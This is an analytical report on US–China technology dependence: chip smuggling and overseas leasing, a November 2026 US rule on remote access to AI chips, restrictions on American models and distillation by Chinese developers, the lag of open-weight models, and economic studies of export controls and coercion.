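Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Moonshot could use chips that Nvidia had not weakened, unlike the H800s that DeepSeek used.

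Before Washington intervened, the Institute for Progress expected the computing power rented by Chinese companies to grow from the equivalent of about one million H100 chips at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase would have been about twice the processing power, on paper, of all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China's AI companies were therefore becoming more dependent on American chips while their government was limiting purchases of the H200.

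The think tank estimates that American chips provide about two-thirds of the AI computing power available to China. Legal purchases account for 18% of the total, smuggling for 22% and foreign leases for 23%.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling vary widely, but all are large. The ones below come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and *Geopolitics of AI*, the Institute for Progress, and Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis.

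| Estimate | Quantity | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all routes | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents; median 660,000 | Through 2025 |
| Epoch AI, through Malaysia only | More than $3 billion worth of chips | 2024–25 |
| Institute for Progress | About 1 million H100 equivalents | By the end of 2026 |
| Nanos and colleagues, total | Chips that draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power | Up to late 2026 |
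| Nanos and colleagues, value | At least $11 billion | 2026 |

Epoch AI's median estimate would have been about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. If the Institute for Progress is right, the powerful chips smuggled into China by late 2026 far outnumbered the H200s that Beijing had let companies import.

The New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security had helped companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years, according to EconoTimes. Chinese universities also bought restricted chips through official procurement contracts.

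Beijing's policy of holding up legal chips while helping to smuggle others could protect Huawei, though it seems odd. Smuggled chips are expensive and come without Nvidia's support, so a company will probably use them only where a Chinese chip isn't good enough. Their high price works somewhat like a tariff. If Beijing admitted 600,000 H200s at their normal price, many more companies could afford to use them for ordinary work.

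### The rule of 19 November

By early November, Nvidia had started to limit the rental business. It told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). The US government then announced a much stricter rule, which took effect on 19 November.

Suppliers anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide advanced AI chips to a data centre if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the limit at a combined processing score of 12 million, calculated the same way as in the chip rules of 2022 and 2023. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s or, according to Cornelißen, about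 330 of the newer B200s.

That is too few to train a leading model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would have been nearly three times the limit, and V3 took unusually little computing power to train. Chinese companies cannot get around the limit by dividing the work between sites, because the rule treats data centres that share work over a network as one. The rule applies to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, so setting up a Singapore subsidiary does not avoid it either.

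Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they do not, they "face future export restrictions". Washington cannot switch off the chips they already own, but it can threaten to stop them buying more. A Malaysian operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips therefore has a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers.

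To curb smuggling, the rule also requires exporters to get licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, even for customers with no connection to China, with an exception for qualifying American companies. A third part makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at factories such as TSMC's and Samsung's without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS is part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, and the unusual authorship suggests that others in the administration had stopped trusting the department with the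 problem, though BIS did not say so in the announcement.

The rule leaves Chinese companies at least one way to rent American chips. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The US government could watch those data centres much more closely than Malaysian ones, and cut them off more easily.

### What happened in the first two weeks

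The effects began before any existing data centre had to comply. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance.

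Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the restrictions could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might reduce its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity.

Start-ups have more to lose because they own fewer chips. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects that companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax will have to rent computing power from Chinese competitors. Insiders cited by Cornelißen say that if Moonshot loses all access to computing power abroad, it might take 12 months or more between major models instead of six, which would delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but is now aiming for the end of the year and may take longer.

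The new rule is probably not the only reason for Z.ai's delay. It took effect on 19 November, too late to have caused much of the delay to a model due that month, although suppliers had begun to withdraw earlier. Cornelißen also blames American measures to stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones.

In December, Chinese companies showed signs of changing what they planned to buy. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says all three are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of its Nvidia budget. Half of 30 billion yuan is about $2.2 billion, nearly a fifth of Huawei's expected chip revenue for 2026.

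Much of the money will go to chips that these companies design or finance themselves. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its unit T-Head, and Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. ByteDance is spending more on its own designs while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese company. These companies are therefore becoming less dependent on Nvidia, but not all of them are becoming dependent on Huawei instead.

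But there may not be enough Chinese chips to buy. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers already wait over a year for the latest chips. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and is steering them towards processes several generations older. The rule that has pushed Alibaba towards its own chips has also made it harder for companies like Alibaba to get them made.

Sources told Reuters that total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies will probably slow, and that Tencent expects to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. If so, Chinese suppliers will receive only part of the money that would have gone to Nvidia, and Chinese developers will have less computing power than they planned.

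### How strong was the hold?

China's government avoided depending on the H200, but its companies became dependent on similar chips leased in Malaysia. Beijing could have discouraged the leases, as it discouraged purchases of the H20, but it apparently thought the computing power was worth the risk. The day after Washington announced the November rule, China condemned it as economic coercion and threatened countermeasures. Smith argues that China protested because it had lost something it needed.

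Within days of the November rule, American and Asian suppliers were halting shipments and Chinese companies were revising their plans. This is the best evidence so far that dependence on American AI chips can give Washington leverage, and it supports Just Security's case for renting out computing power instead of selling chips. Reagan's turbine embargo had less effect in 1982, partly because the Soviet gas industry had years of spare parts. A company that rents computing power has no stock to use up, apart from any chips it already owns.

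Washington has used this leverage to slow Chinese AI rather than trade it for a concession. That may have been its aim, but Chinese companies now have a much stronger reason to find other suppliers. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China had learned that "it cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". Experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also predict that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. They have an interest in discouraging controls, but Tencent's budget supports their prediction.

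Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted in December 2025 that China would buy American chips to learn from them and then build its own, whatever Washington hoped. She also thought that imposing controls and then backing down weakened Washington's future controls. Chinese companies have not decided how much of their budgets to move because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. If they expect it to relent, they have less reason to pay for the slow work of moving their software to Chinese chips. Strict enforcement would leave them with less computing power in 2027 and create a larger market for substitutes.

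Beijing could still reduce the damage by using the H200s in Hong Kong. If all 600,000 are still there, they could replace more than half of the computing power that Chinese companies were renting abroad. Beijing would have to let in large numbers of the chips it spent most of 2026 keeping out, but once they were on the mainland, Washington could not easily take them back.

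## Access to American AI models

American AI models stay under the seller's control, like rented chips and unlike chips a customer has bought. When a Chinese company pays to use OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, the model runs on computers that the seller owns or rents, and the seller can close the account immediately.

Customers keep the answers they get from an American model, and a developer with enough good answers can use them to train a competing model. A buyer who wants to copy an Nvidia chip, by contrast, still needs a factory that can make it. Selling access to a model therefore gives the seller leverage over its customers but may also help competitors build their own.

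### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Google researchers named the technique in 2015, and developers everywhere use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The developer asks the teacher questions, saves the good answers, and trains the student to assign a higher probability to each saved answer.

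AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that training Chinese models on the output of American ones had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to companies short of computing power because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

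An older model can still serve as the teacher. In February 2026 researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described training a smaller model to organise teams of AI agents, with the help of plans written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Closing a developer's account does not delete the answers it has already saved. But distillation does not reproduce everything the teacher can do, and training the student still requires chips.

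### How American companies closed access

OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in China, and China's internet filters blocked it. Chinese programmers still built OpenAI's models into their software. In June 2024 OpenAI told them it would block this use from 9 July. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud business, said its service in China had not changed, so the block was incomplete.

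Within days, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu offered OpenAI's users free trials and help switching. Changing models is much easier than leaving CUDA, since a program sends a model ordinary text and gets text back. Programmers mostly have to redirect requests, adjust their instructions and test the results. Access to a model creates little lock-in unless the alternatives are much worse.

The Chinese companies were already offering their own models before OpenAI's block, so the block did not prompt them to start. DeepSeek had released V2 in May 2024 at such a low price that Alibaba and Baidu cut theirs. The block did bring these companies customers, as the self-reliance argument predicts.

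Anthropic went further in September 2025 by refusing to serve any company more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever it operated. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Zhipu offered Claude's users a cheap coding plan, and in November ByteDance removed Claude from its coding tool, Trae. Zhipu's coding product later attracted more customers than its servers could handle, though nobody has shown how many of them had switched from Claude.

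Neither restriction ended distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory published in September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) of taking billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. They said this breached the sellers' terms and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to the scale and targeting of these campaigns. Chinese officials had made a similar distinction in July, when they defended distillation to American officials as standard practice and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but they promised nothing specific.

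The advisory recommended defences but banned nothing. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively that month. Chinese researchers say the newest GPT and Claude models put a statistical fingerprint in their text, and that suspicious accounts get weaker answers.

In November these defences began to affect Chinese release schedules, just as Washington restricted rented computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the defences helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which has roughly three trillion parameters. Meanwhile Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

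GLM-5.4 is the sort of response to expect if refusing to sell makes a rival self-reliant, though Z.ai must have begun designing it before November. The restrictions have also hurt Chinese developers. One researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that many colleagues were thinking of giving up model training altogether.

### Does copying keep the student behind?

One argument is that distillation confines a follower to imitation. The training pushes the student model towards the teacher's answers and does not reward better ones. If the teacher cannot solve a problem, the student has no solution to copy. The answers also leave out most of what a developer needs to build the next teacher, such as the design of the model, the methods that trained it and the experiments that failed. The researchers in Shanghai who trained Qwen on o1's answers themselves warned that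 relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, much as the Soviet computer industry waited for IBM's.

A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher, though. If a teacher solves a mathematics problem in six attempts out of ten and the developer keeps only the correct solutions, the student learns from better work than the teacher usually produces and may succeed more often. *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2*, a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in November 2024, reported that a student trained on o1's reasoning had narrowly beaten o1-preview, an early version of o1, on an American mathematics competition. OpenAI released the full o1 a few weeks later.

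A student can also go on learning without its teacher. DeepSeek worked out a cheap way to do this in *DeepSeekMath*, published in February 2024. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program marks each right or wrong. Each answer then gets a score:

score = (its mark − the group's average mark) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If four answers out of sixteen are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek's method saves the expense of the second large model that earlier methods usually needed to estimate how well the model being trained should do.

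*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with V3 and let it practise without giving it worked examples of long reasoning. Practice raised the model's score on the 2024 edition of the same mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The American advisory says that DeepSeek distilled American models to train both V3 and R1. DeepSeek has acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with text written by OpenAI's models, but denies distilling them deliberately. Even if the advisory is right about V3, distillation would explain a better starting point, but the later improvement came from practice that no American model marked.

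Some of the original Chinese work concerns the internal design of models, which a developer cannot learn from another model's answers. A model writing a long text has to store information about every earlier word, which takes up a lot of a chip's memory. *DeepSeek-V2* (2024) introduced a way to compress this information that made it 93% smaller than in DeepSeek's previous model. The compression was especially useful to a company short of good chips.

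Moonshot's *Attention Residuals* (2026) changed how a model's layers pass on their results. Normally each layer adds its result to a running total, so later layers receive everything mixed together. Moonshot's method lets a layer give more weight to some groups of earlier layers than to others. A model built this way needed 20% less computing power for training to match an ordinary one. Moonshot used the method in Kimi K3.

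Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, credits K3 to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and design, done with far fewer resources than its American competitors had. K3 came first in one ranking of models on writing code for web pages, ahead of every American model. That result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the imitation argument.

Imitating American models may still keep Chinese developers from taking the lead. OpenAI showed that training a model to reason at length was worth doing before DeepSeek released R1, and Chinese models have come close to the best American ones without passing them overall. But a shortage of chips could also explain this, since it would keep even a very original developer behind, and DeepSeek's founder blamed chips. *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-V2* both appeared before OpenAI blocked access from China, so losing access to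 American models cannot be why Chinese developers became original.

### Three months behind, or six

The best open-weight model is Chinese. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures their lag behind closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

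This measure depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day each day since. It will shrink again if Moonshot releases a better model. American companies may also have reached the same score earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true gap is wider.

Other studies measure different things. Epoch AI averages the lag in general ability over 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. For hacking and other cybersecurity skills there are two studies, one by Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and one by Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

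| Source | Ability | Open-weight models compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026 average | General | The best at each date | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Several | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

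AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so Chinese developers had been catching up there too. Barry's figure comes from a different set of tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened since July.

People disagree about how much distillation explains this closeness. The security agencies call it the core of the six companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that the American government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

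A few thousand well-chosen answers late in training can teach a model a skill that it would not pick up from ordinary web pages, so the volume of text copied from American models doesn't show how much the copying helped. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even ten billion tokens from American models would have been less than 0.1 per cent of that.

In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek's own researchers put the gap at three to six months and thought it could reach nine if American companies stopped distillation completely, according to Parekh's summary of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. By that estimate, distillation narrows the gap by roughly three to six months, which is a lot when the whole gap is about that size. The estimate also suggests that Chinese developers would stay within a year of the frontier without distillation, at least if they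 kept their chips. Somala and Bye put Huawei four years behind Nvidia, so access to American chips has probably done at least as much as distillation to keep Chinese models close.

There has been little time to check the forecast. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released it in the summer, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November, two months after the crackdown on distillation began. Moonshot had probably collected much of its training data by then, so the models it and Z.ai release in 2027 will be a better test.

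### American companies that build on Chinese models

American companies can also come to depend on Chinese models. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, trained its Composer 2 model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Price is part of the appeal of open models. Mozilla found that in September the best one scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much to use.

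Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that giving away K3's weights can spread the model far beyond the computers Moonshot controls. This helps Moonshot because it cannot get enough chips, and American businesses can run its models on their own chips.

These American companies depend on Moonshot or Alibaba much less than a Chinese customer depended on Anthropic in 2025. Once a company has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot switch the model off, so Beijing would have little to threaten the company with. Beijing could stop Chinese developers from publishing new models, but American users would still have their current ones, which would slowly fall out of date. To replace its model, a company like Cursor would have to repeat its extra training on another one, but its programmers would not have to learn a new platform.

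American companies already have a domestic substitute for Chinese open-weight models in Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on 1 December. Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the most advanced closed models, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, American companies that wanted the newest downloadable model would be set back about three months, or they could pay more for a closed one. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have forced American companies to give up cheap models that China cannot take back.

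## Economic models and studies of many firms

Economists compare cases of dependence by asking what the customer would lose if the supplier stopped selling. Washington can cut off a Malaysian data centre's supply of new Nvidia chips within days, but Moonshot cannot take back a model that an American company has downloaded. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) traces this approach to Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a country's dependence on a trading partner is determined by how well it could replace that partner. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) builds a model on the same idea and adds the buyer's response.

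### How dependence becomes power

The model has one dominant country and many others. First, every government sets its taxes, subsidies and limits on imports. Then the dominant country threatens to cut off something the others buy unless they pay it or make concessions. A country gives in if doing so harms it less than losing the supply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns 100 with the foreign supply and 60 without it. The seller can demand concessions worth up to 40, which would leave the company with 60. Now suppose the company's government spends 10 on a domestic alternative that would let the company earn 90 after a cut-off. The seller can then demand only 10. After paying for the alternative, the country is left with 80 instead of 60, even if the company never uses the alternative.

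Companies would not build enough of these alternatives on their own. Clayton and colleagues use payment systems as their main example. A payment system becomes more useful as more banks join it, so one big system is efficient, while national systems stay small and unattractive. Nvidia's CUDA software works similarly, because each new programmer adds to the code and experience that others can use. The seller wants customers to rely on it even more than is efficient, because that keeps the alternatives weak. Lutnick's plan to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology closely fits this part of the model.

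But the buyers' governments anticipate the threat. In the simplest version of the model, each one restricts the foreign service as much as it can and subsidises its own. Every country loses the benefits of a shared system, and all of them would have been better off with no coercion and no defences against it. In this model, governments pursue self-reliance because they expect a refusal, so they can start while the seller is still selling. Beijing behaved much like this when it discouraged purchases of the H20 and held up the H200.

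### The value of a promise

The seller can do better by limiting its own demands. If the seller in the invented example promises never to ask for more than 15, the buyer's country keeps 85 without building an alternative, which is more than the 80 it would have if it built one. The seller gets 15 instead of 10. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant country may gain from rules that bind only itself.

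A promise to keep selling has to be credible. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes the international institutions that the United States built after the Second World War as commitment devices. American chip policy has moved away from such commitments. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) notes that Washington has bypassed the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral agreement on exports with military uses, in a series of controls since 2018. The sudden H20 ban of April 2025 also made any promise to keep selling harder to believe.

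The model fits the chip dispute less well in one respect. It assumes the seller wants concessions and would rather not carry out its threat. Many supporters of chip controls want to slow Chinese AI, and for them a promise to keep selling would defeat the policy's purpose.

### Why the last few per cent matter

Clayton and colleagues also find that a seller's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of a product. Their estimates rely on a standard formula for how buyers combine inputs. In its simplest form, losing a supplier multiplies the cost of doing the same work by

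(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

where s is the supplier's share of spending on the input and e measures how readily buyers switch. If e is 3, an assumed value, a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price cuts its relative sales by about 3%. Losing a supplier with 95% of the market then multiplies costs by 4.5. At 85% the figure is 2.6, and at 50% it is 1.4. A country can therefore weaken a supplier's hold a great deal with a fairly small industry of its own.

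Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% before the controls to 50% in May 2025. By this formula, Nvidia had already lost most of its hold on China. But the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell more at the same price. Chinese chipmakers could not do that in late 2026, so the cut-off of rented computing power that November probably hurt more than market shares suggest.

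### When a refusal leads to research

In a simple model of innovation, a company should go ahead with a research project if the chance that it succeeds, p, times the profit from success, V, is greater than the project's cost, C. Refusing to sell raises V, because customers who have lost the foreign product will buy a domestic one. But it can also lower p and raise C if researchers need foreign tools, parts or colleagues.

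Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, discuss both effects. In China, imported technology has generally helped companies with their own research instead of replacing it, so losing the imports can interrupt projects and reduce the profits that pay for them. A company close to the world's best has a better chance of replacing the lost technology itself. This would help explain why Chinese firms have done much better with etching tools than with EUV machines.

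A refusal to sell may also change little. Hayakawa and Yang point out that the company refused a product may have stockpiled it, may get it through another firm, or may not have needed much of it. Government subsidies may cover the company's losses.

China has also restricted sales, cutting its export quotas for rare earths in 2010. Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that this led to new supplies elsewhere and more innovation in industries that use the metals (discussed in Liu, Liu and colleagues, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, 2025). Those industries were spread across the world and could still buy nearly everything else they needed, so they were more likely to succeed than a Chinese company trying to build an EUV machine.

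### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a rival makes 1 unit of computing power in year 0. If the leading country refuses to sell it any, the rival's industry has the home market to itself and grows 60% a year. If the leader sells it 3 units a year, the rival's industry loses orders and grows only 30% a year. The table adds purchases to domestic output.

| Year | New units, no sales | New units, with sales | Total so far, no sales | Total so far, with sales |
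|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 4.30 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 4.69 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 4.10 | 5.20 | 9.3 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 6.55 | 5.86 | 15.8 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 10.49 | 6.71 | 26.3 | 30.8 |
| 6 | 16.78 | 7.83 | 43.1 | 38.6 |

Buying lets the rival add more computing power each year than it would without sales until year 4, when it would add 5.86 units with sales and 6.55 without. The running total also matters, because chips last for several years. Buying keeps that total higher until year 6, when it would be 38.6 units with sales and 43.1 without.

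The result depends heavily on how much the sales slow the rival's own industry. If domestic output still grows 60% a year, the rival has 3 more units every year than it would without the sales, so selling never holds it back. If the sales reduce growth only to 50%, buying keeps the rival ahead in new units until year 6 and in total units until year 8.

The outcome also depends on the terms of sale. If purchases grow by 30% a year, as they might under a sliding scale, instead of staying at 3 units, buying gives the rival more new computing power until year 7.

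If the leader sells for three years and stops in year 3, the rival makes only 2.2 units that year, compared with 4.1 if it had never been able to buy. If its industry then grows 60% a year again, its output stays about 16 months behind where an early refusal would have put it. But it also has the 13 units it made or bought in the first three years, so its running total stays higher than it would have been under an early refusal through year 4.

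A rival that expects the cut-off would try to keep its own industry from slowing down. Beijing seems to have tried this in 2026 by letting in H200s mainly for training. If that works, China gets the 3 units without losing much domestic growth.

### Why timelines divide the two sides

People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whether to sell, because they may think different years matter most. Someone who expects AI to become decisive for economic or military power in year 3 should want to refuse, since selling would give the rival about twice as much total computing power by then. Someone who thinks year 8 matters more should want to sell, since by then the rival would be adding only 11 units a year with sales, compared with 43 without them.

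A reader could therefore agree with Brookings' February 2026 commentary about the chip industry but still oppose the sales it favoured, if they did not accept its claim that AI progress had levelled off.

The leader's own growth complicates the case for selling. Suppose the leader makes 25 units in year 0 and also grows 60% a year. Without sales, the rival's new computing power stays at 4% of the leader's output, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei and Nvidia in 2026. With sales, that share starts at 16% and falls to 3.6% in year 4 and about 1% in year 8. Refusing to sell makes the rival's industry larger in the long run, but the rival closes the gap only if it grows faster than the leader.

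People who doubt that sales slow the rival's industry should oppose selling on any timeline, at least if their only aim is to limit the rival's computing power. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much, if at all, sales slow that industry's growth. Studies of restricted firms do not measure this effect for AI chips, but they show what companies did after losing American supplies.

### Costs to American suppliers

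In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined American companies whose Chinese customers were added to the Entity List or one of two related lists. The sample covers 156 suppliers and 250 announcements between 2010 and 2022. In the first three weeks or so after each announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% relative to what the wider market would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the suppliers lost about $130 billion in total.

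Those figures measure what investors expected, which can differ from what the companies later lost. The researchers also compared suppliers' accounts with those of other similarly sized American exporters to China in the same industry. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Banks also charged them more for loans.

Suppliers did not find enough new customers elsewhere in the following three years. They also dropped more Chinese customers that were not on any list, and took on fewer new Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers may have feared that these customers would pass the goods on to a listed firm, or that Washington would restrict them next.

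The study's main weakness is how the researchers chose cases for the accounting comparison. When the US government had listed several parts of a Chinese group at different times, they kept an American supplier only if the first listing had also hurt its share price the most. This removed 17 of the 156 suppliers and probably made the average harm look larger. The results without this filter were similar but less precise.

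These averages may not apply to Nvidia today. Most of the data come from before the AI boom, and Huang has since said that Nvidia's chips were sold out. A company with more demand than supply can replace a lost Chinese order much more easily, unless it designed the chip for China, as Nvidia did with the H20.

Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in suppliers' capital spending, which counts somewhat against ITIF's argument that chip firms need foreign revenue to fund their next products. But capital spending goes mostly to buildings and equipment, so it is a poor measure of research. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that the share of American exports subject to export controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so the costs of controls probably apply to more trade than they used to.

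### Sales that moved to other countries

Some of the business went to America's allies. Bonnet and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre compared monthly exports of chips and chipmaking equipment before and after four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023. They measured the changes against exports of products and to destinations that the controls didn't cover. American chip exports to China fell by 21%, while other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, or roughly $11.5 billion a year.

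The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. China had therefore replaced some American suppliers without becoming self-reliant. The study's data end in August 2024, so part of the rise could be stockpiling before Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules. The study also does not separate machines that can make advanced chips from those that cannot, because its trade categories include both.

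A substitute supplier is not always available. An earlier American rule, which took effect in June 2007, restricted sales to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. Liu and colleagues found that affected Chinese firms' imports of these products from all foreign suppliers combined fell by 55%.

### What happened to restricted Chinese firms

Four studies compare changes in restricted Chinese firms with changes in similar firms over the same years. Liu and colleagues study importers affected by the 2007 rule. *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, looks at patents by firms on the Entity List. Hayakawa and Yang look at listed firms' spending on research. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), examines company accounts.

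| Study | Restricted firms | Comparison firms | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of products under the 2007 rule, followed to 2013 | Importers of products that officials considered but left out | Research spending up 49%; patent applications up 41%; sales down 3% |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 firms on the Entity List, 2006–2021 | Similar firms among about 28,000 that regularly file patents | Fewer patents, of lower quality |
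| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List firms with shares traded in Shanghai or Shenzhen, 2015–2022 | Traded firms with similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies | No significant change in research spending; assets down 6%; subsidies up 23% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 firms on the Entity List, 2012–2024 | Similar firms not on the list | Revenue down 58%; employment down 33%; assets down 36% |

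The 2007 rule makes a good experiment because American officials first proposed to control 77 types of product and then dropped 18. Importers of the dropped products show roughly what would have happened without controls. But officials chose which products to drop partly by military usefulness and partly by whether China could buy them elsewhere, so the two groups of importers may have differed in other ways. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the rise in patents remained statistically significant, but the rise in research spending did not.

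The drop in patents that Cao and colleagues found seems to contradict this, but importers in 2007 lost only particular products, while firms on the Entity List also lost American research partners. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors before, and firms that already had many patents suffered less. The simple innovation model would predict this pattern if losing colleagues lowers the chance of success, especially for firms with less experience of their own. The main weakness of this evidence is that a firm under American scrutiny may also have become less willing to publish its inventions, in which case its patents would fall more than its research.

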